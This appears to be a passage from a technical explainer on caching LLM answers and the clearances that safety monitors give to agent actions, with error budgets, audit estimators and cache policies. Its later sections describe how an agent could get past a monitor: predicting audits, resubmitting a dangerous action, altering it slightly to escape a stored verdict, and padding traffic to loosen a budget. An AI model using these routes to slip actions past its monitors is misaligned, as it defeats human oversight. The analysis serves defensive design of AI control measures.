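Conformal calibration sets one threshold for the whole cache using a labeled sample. In the version that Cui and colleagues tested, the model answers every request in the first tenth of the stream, which shows which reuses would have been wrong. The standard rule then picks the loosest threshold that satisfies

(errors in the sample + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *δ*

where *n* is the number of requests in the sample. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next request goes wrong. With 4,500 requests and a budget of 1%, the threshold may produce at most 44 errors in the sample. The cache keeps this threshold for the rest of the stream.

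The method assumes nothing about the shape of a curve, but it does require the requests to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. Real requests often aren't exchangeable, because users, software and topics change and the cache grows.

Cui and colleagues tested this on 45,000 classification prompts sorted by class, so the first tenth differed from the rest. The threshold calibrated on that first tenth met the 1% error limit there, but the method never checked it again, and 11.4% to 12.5% of requests got a wrong answer.

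### Surplus

Surplus, the system that Cui and colleagues propose, keeps checking. It works as follows:

1. It gives each request a risk score, an estimate of how likely the closest stored answer is to be wrong. Paraphrases of one question share their evidence, so a new entry doesn't start from nothing.
2. It sorts the scores into 48 bins and reuses answers only for requests in the bins that are currently open, starting with the lowest risk.
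3. It sends a random fifth of the requests it could have answered to the model, as audits.
4. Every 100 requests, it estimates how many errors each bin adds. It opens bins only as long as a cautious estimate of the total stays below three quarters of the budget.
5. A ledger compares the estimated errors so far with the number the budget has allowed so far. If the errors run ahead, Surplus closes bins.

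Requests that go to the model anyway provide comparisons without extra model calls, including for the closed bins. Surplus can therefore detect that a closed bin has become safe without first reusing answers from it.

The test paired each of five streams with each of three budgets (0.5%, 1% and 2%), giving 15 cells. A method counted as staying within the budget in a cell only if it did so in every run.

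| Method | Cells in which it held the budget | Worst error, as a multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.97 | 9 of 15 | 10.3 |
| Fixed threshold of 0.99 | 10 of 15 | 5.2 |
| Conformal calibration | 12 of 15 | 18.0 |
| vCache | 14 of 15 | 1.4 |
| Surplus | 15 of 15 | 0.84 |

vCache's one failure was on the sorted stream, where requests are not independent draws from one distribution. Surplus also reused more answers than vCache on the three shuffled streams, by 40% overall. On the sorted stream with a budget of 1%, however, it reused slightly fewer (36.4% of requests against 38.9%).

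Surplus has a good record but no proof that it will always stay within its budget, and a sudden enough change could presumably cause many errors before the next update. The continuous checks seem to matter, since errors on the sorted stream reached 1.23 times the budget when Cui and colleagues removed both the free comparisons and the ledger.

### Checking a match before reusing it

A cache can also have a second model check each doubtful match. In Xin and Abouelseoud's design, the cache reuses an answer if the similarity is at least 0.97 and asks the main model if it is below a lower limit, such as 0.80. For similarities in between, a small model decides whether the old answer fits the new question. The user waits for this check, which added about 9 to 19 milliseconds per request on average.

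If the benchmark's own labels replaced the small model, acting as a perfect checker, the cache could reuse answers for up to 21 percentage points more of the chat prompts and 28 points more of the searches than with a fixed threshold at the same error rate.

An off-the-shelf checker achieved little of this, gaining 0.9 to 3.1 points on chat prompts. On searches it did worse than the fixed threshold at five of six settings and tied at the sixth, because it ranked doubtful matches less accurately than plain similarity did. After Xin and Abouelseoud trained the same small model on earlier matches from each stream, it beat the fixed threshold at all 18 settings they tested on three datasets. The largest gains on each dataset were 6.9, 2.3 and 0.9 points.

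The training tolerated up to about 30% wrong labels on those datasets but failed on three and a half years of one company's customer support messages. There, it lowered the checker's chance of ranking a right match above a wrong one from 86% to 68%. The share of doubtful matches that were really reusable had risen from 1.0% in the training period to 5.2% afterwards. A simple statistical test on that share, applied afterwards to the same data, detected the rise partway through the later period. An operator who trains a checker on old verdicts should therefore monitor that share for changes.

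In *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures*, Singh, Wang and colleagues (2026) run the judge after the user has received an answer, and the cache uses the matches it approves for later requests. They put the added error rate at no more than the share of approvals that are wrong times the share of requests that approved matches serve. If 2% of approvals are wrong and approved matches serve 10% of requests, the added error rate is at most 0.2%. This assumes that wrongly approved matches are not used more often than the others, which is risky for safety verdicts because someone who finds a false clearance will want to use it often.

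### Estimating errors from audits

The ledger in Surplus relies partly on a formula that any operator can use. Suppose the cache could answer a request from a stored verdict. With probability *a*, the operator has the request judged afresh instead, and otherwise the cache returns the stored verdict. Now consider a request whose stored verdict is wrong:

- With probability *a*, an audit finds the error, and the cache doesn't return it.
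- With probability 1 − *a*, the cache returns the wrong verdict and nobody notices.

If every error that an audit finds counts as (1 − *a*)/*a* errors returned, the expected count for this request is *a* × (1 − *a*)/*a* = 1 − *a*. That is exactly the probability that the cache returned the error. Adding up over all requests gives

estimated errors returned = (1 − *a*)/*a* × errors found by audits

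The argument applies to each request separately, so it holds regardless of the order in which requests arrive or whether their difficulty changes. Each decision to audit must be a fresh random draw that doesn't depend on the request. If an agent could predict the audits, it could submit a dangerous change when none was due.

With *a* = 2%, each error found in an audit represents an estimated 49 errors returned. If audits find three, the estimate is 147, but three findings are statistically compatible with anything from about 30 to 430. If the cache has handled 20,000 requests, a 1% budget allows 200 errors, so three findings aren't enough to tell whether the cache has exceeded its budget.

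More frequent audits give a more precise estimate. If *W* requests have a wrong stored verdict, the estimate of *W* has a standard deviation of √(*W*(1 − *a*)/*a*), where *a* is the audit rate. For *W* = 150, that is about 86 at an audit rate of 2% and about 24 at the 20% that Surplus uses. But auditing a fifth of reusable cases gives up a fifth of the savings.

An operator can audit some kinds of cases more often than others, as long as it weights each error found according to the audit rate for that kind of case. For instance, if audits cover half of the reused clearances for commands that delete data, each error found stands for one other error that was returned without an audit. If audits cover 1% of the reused clearances for commands that run tests, each error found stands for 99 others.

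### How many clean audits a low rate requires

If the audits find no errors, the estimated error rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. When a share *r* of reusable verdicts is wrong, the probability that *n* random audits find no error is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*r*. So after *n* clean audits, the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three.

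An operator needs about 30,000 audits that find no errors to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 reused verdicts are wrong. At an audit rate of 2%, collecting them takes 1.5 million reusable requests. A monitor that takes 1.57 seconds per review could judge the 30,000 cases in 13 hours, but a person who spends two minutes on each would need 1,000 hours. If the audits find one error, the required number rises to about 47,000.

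The result also describes an average over the period of the audits. If collecting them took a year and the monitor's model changed in the tenth month, most of the audits concern the old model. The formula for how long a clearance lasts has a related problem, because it applies to the future but uses a rate of harmful changes that the operator can only estimate from the past.

### Building up trust in a single entry

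An entry that covers many similar requests may be much better or worse than the cache average. In *Many Steps into One*, Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) study agents that store the result of a long chain of reasoning and reuse it for later questions of the same type. They treat the decision to trust such an entry as a test that continues with every audit.

A simple version of the test distinguishes an entry that is right 99% of the time from one that is right at most 90%. The score starts at zero. Each audit that finds the entry right adds ln(0.99/0.90), or about 0.095, and each that finds it wrong adds ln(0.01/0.10), or about −2.3. The cache may use the entry once the score reaches ln 20, or about 3. An entry that is right at most 90% of the time then has at most a 5% chance of ever passing. An entry with no failures passes after 32 audits, and each failure cancels about 24 successes.

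If auditors check one request in ten, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, 32 audits take about 320 requests. The test must restart whenever the underlying facts change. Entries for popular questions can therefore pass the test, but the facts behind many rarely requested entries will change first. For such entries, Zhou and colleagues prove that no method as safe as theirs can avoid most of the fresh work in the worst case.

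An entry that has passed can still go bad later, and a simple count of successes and failures is slow to reveal this. If an entry's failure rate rises from 5% to 25%, it still succeeds three times for every failure, so a counter that weights both equally keeps rising. The best weighting for this change counts one failure as about seven successes. Zhou and colleagues replayed 156 entries that had gone bad and found that counters with equal weights left about half of them in use at the end, compared with 2% when each entry had suitable weights.

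### When the fresh verdict is also wrong

All these methods require a way to tell which reused answers were wrong. vCache treats the model's fresh answer as correct, so the error budget limits how often the cache disagrees with the model. This suits an operator who wants the cache to behave like the model, but it is much less useful when the model is often wrong. Zhou and colleagues built a cache like vCache on top of small models that answered most of their test questions incorrectly. They found that 62% to 92% of the reused answers were wrong when measured against the correct answers.

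Surplus has the same limitation. Its developers write that its budget is only as strict as the signal that labels the answers, and their human reviewers judged search results more strictly than the benchmark did. Xin and Abouelseoud found errors in the other direction as well. They estimate that over 80% of the near-identical matches that the benchmarks labeled wrong were in fact reusable. (One person did the checking, partly on cases that a language model had preselected.)

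An audit by the same monitor that gave the stored verdict can repeat its mistake. Suppose a fresh judgment recognizes only a share *d* of the wrong clearances. An audit rate of *a* then works like a rate of *ad*, and each error found stands for (1 − *ad*)/(*ad*) errors returned. With *a* = 2% and *d* = 50%, three errors found give an estimate of 297 instead of 147, and the 30,000 clean audits become 60,000. The monitor's ordinary miss rate is the wrong source for *d*, because the stored false clearances are cases the monitor has already misjudged once.

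Fresh judgments also raise false alarms. At the 0.4% rate of Anthropic's full procedure, 30,000 audits would produce about 120 false alarms, while a cache with one wrong clearance in 10,000 would contribute three real errors. A person therefore has to check every disagreement before it enters the formula. That is feasible for about 120 cases, but it doesn't reveal the dangers that both judgments missed. To estimate *d*, people need to examine a random sample of the audits in which the stored and fresh verdicts agreed, or the operator can mix in cases already known to be dangerous.

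### What the average leaves out

An error budget counts every mistake equally. If 1% of requests are commands that could destroy a company's data, a cache that wrongly approves all of them still meets a 1% budget, provided it makes no other mistakes. The number of errors allowed also grows with traffic, so an agent raises it by running thousands of harmless commands.

An operator can limit this problem by setting a separate error budget for each kind of action and counting false clearances apart from wrong blocks. The rule of three then applies to each kind separately. If commands that could destroy data come up 2,000 times a year, auditing all of them without finding an error shows only that fewer than about 1 in 670 clearances are wrong. The operator would also have judged every case afresh, so reusing verdicts would have saved no work. For rare and severe dangers, it is simpler not to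 reuse clearances at all.

Reusing verdicts is not worthwhile at any budget for actions whose verdict depends on intent. AgentTrust's similarity cache failed on actions of this kind. A system like Surplus would detect the errors and send nearly all such actions to the monitor, which is correct but saves no work.

*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies requests crafted to match a stored entry. An error rate measured on ordinary traffic doesn't cover these requests.

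### Repeated attempts at the same action

An agent may also submit the same dangerous action repeatedly. Suppose the monitor misses it 1% of the time and its judgments are independent. If the monitor judges each attempt afresh, the probability that it misses at least one of *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 95% for 300 attempts. If the cache stores the first verdict and reuses it, the probability is only 1%, but a wrong first verdict lets all 300 attempts through. On average, three attempts get through under either policy.

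If one success does all the harm, as when an agent sends a secret key to an outsider, the stored verdict is much safer because it gives the agent one chance instead of the 300 it would get with fresh judging.

Fresh judging is safer when the worst outcome is that everything fails together. Suppose the agent installs the same faulty change on 300 servers, with a separate approval for each. With fresh judging, the company will probably have to repair a few servers, whereas a stored verdict creates a 1% chance of losing all of them. Fresh judging also lets the overseer catch the danger at a later approval, which a cache prevents.

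An operator can also treat the two verdicts differently. The table compares four policies over 300 attempts. For harmless actions, the figures are based on the assumptions that each fresh judgment has a 0.4% chance of wrongly blocking the action and that nobody appeals.

| Policy | Chance that a dangerous action gets through at least once | Average number of dangerous attempts that get through | Average number of harmless attempts blocked |
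|---|---|---|---|
| Judge every attempt afresh | 95% | 3 | 1.2 |
| Store the first verdict | 1% | 3 | 1.2 |
| Store only "unsafe" and judge again after every "safe" | 1% | 0.01 | 126 |
| Store both, but audit 2% of reused clearances | 1% | 0.5 | 5 |

Under the third policy, the monitor checks an action again on every attempt and blocks it permanently after the first "unsafe" verdict, so a dangerous action gets through only until the monitor first catches it. But a harmless action that comes up 300 times has a 70% chance of being wrongly blocked at some point. The policy therefore works only if people can easily get a block reviewed.

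The fourth policy looks like the best compromise for common actions. An audit that returns "unsafe" replaces the stored clearance, so a false clearance lasts about 50 more attempts on average instead of all 300. The operator still avoids 98% of the repeated judgments.

These advantages disappear if the agent can get a new key by changing the action slightly. Adding a blank line is enough to change an exact hash, so every version gets a fresh judgment. This is another reason to match "unsafe" verdicts more loosely than "safe" ones.

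The figures also assume that the monitor's repeated judgments of the same action are independent. At the other extreme, the monitor always misses the same 1% of dangerous actions and always catches the rest. All four policies then let a dangerous action through with probability 1%, and an action that gets through once gets through 300 times. Audits by the same monitor would never find it. An operator can see which case is closer to the truth by having the monitor judge each of a set of known dangerous actions many times. If a few actions account for nearly all the misses, judging again won't help much, and the audits need a different kind of checker.
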